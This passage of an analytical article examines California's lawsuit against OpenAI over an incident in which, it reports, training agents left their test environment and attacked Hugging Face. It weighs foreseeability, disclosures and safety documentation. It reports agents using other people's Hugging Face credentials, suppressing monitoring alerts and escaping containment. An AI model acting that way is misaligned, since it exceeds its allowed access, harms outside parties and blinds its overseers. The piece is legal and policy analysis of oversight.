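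The state also claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing what he counts as an incident, since 80 break-ins would be far more serious than 80 attempts to cheat on a test.

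These are allegations, and the court does not appear to have ruled on them by early December. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI may be no worse than its competitors, but the problem is also easier to foresee.

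### How earlier records could affect the dispute

Disputes about foreseeability depend partly on what a developer knew, or should have known, before the harm, and either side can use the same record to support its case.

| Record | How it could help the developer | How it could help the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment that lists harm to outsiders | Shows that the developer considered the danger and chose controls for stated reasons | Shows that it knew of the danger, especially if it never put those controls in place |
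| Controls on outbound traffic | Show an attempt to prevent harm | Show that the developer already recognised this kind of risk |
| The 27 June alert | Shows that monitoring worked and staff investigated | Shows that staff let the run continue |
| The repairs of 5–6 July | Show a quick response | Show that testing restarted before OpenAI understood the problem |
| No assessment at all | Leaves less direct proof of what the developer knew | Leaves little proof that it took care |

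The strength of each side's argument depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. OpenAI has a good argument that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. It calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and some of the software flaws involved were previously unknown. But the events of May and June make the state's argument much stronger if the court asks more broadly whether anyone could have predicted that agents might leave their test environment and harm an outside company.

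It also matters when the company learned of each event. In late May, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI's report doesn't establish that anyone knew about this apparent direct warning at the time. An event can be logged without anyone reading the entry. A dated note from the reviewer would show what the company knew and when, although it might embarrass the company later.

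This gives developers a reason to document less. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosures about agents that suppressed monitoring alerts, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing so much. But staying silent offers little protection if logs, alerts and victims' records survive. His office had also announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), so the state may have unpublished internal records. A developer that recorded its reasons for continuing at least has a defence to offer, if those reasons were sensible at the time.

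In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such a document would be most useful in a dispute if it named the outside parties at risk and the events that would make the developer stop. If the developer continued training after one of those events, the document would be strong evidence against it.
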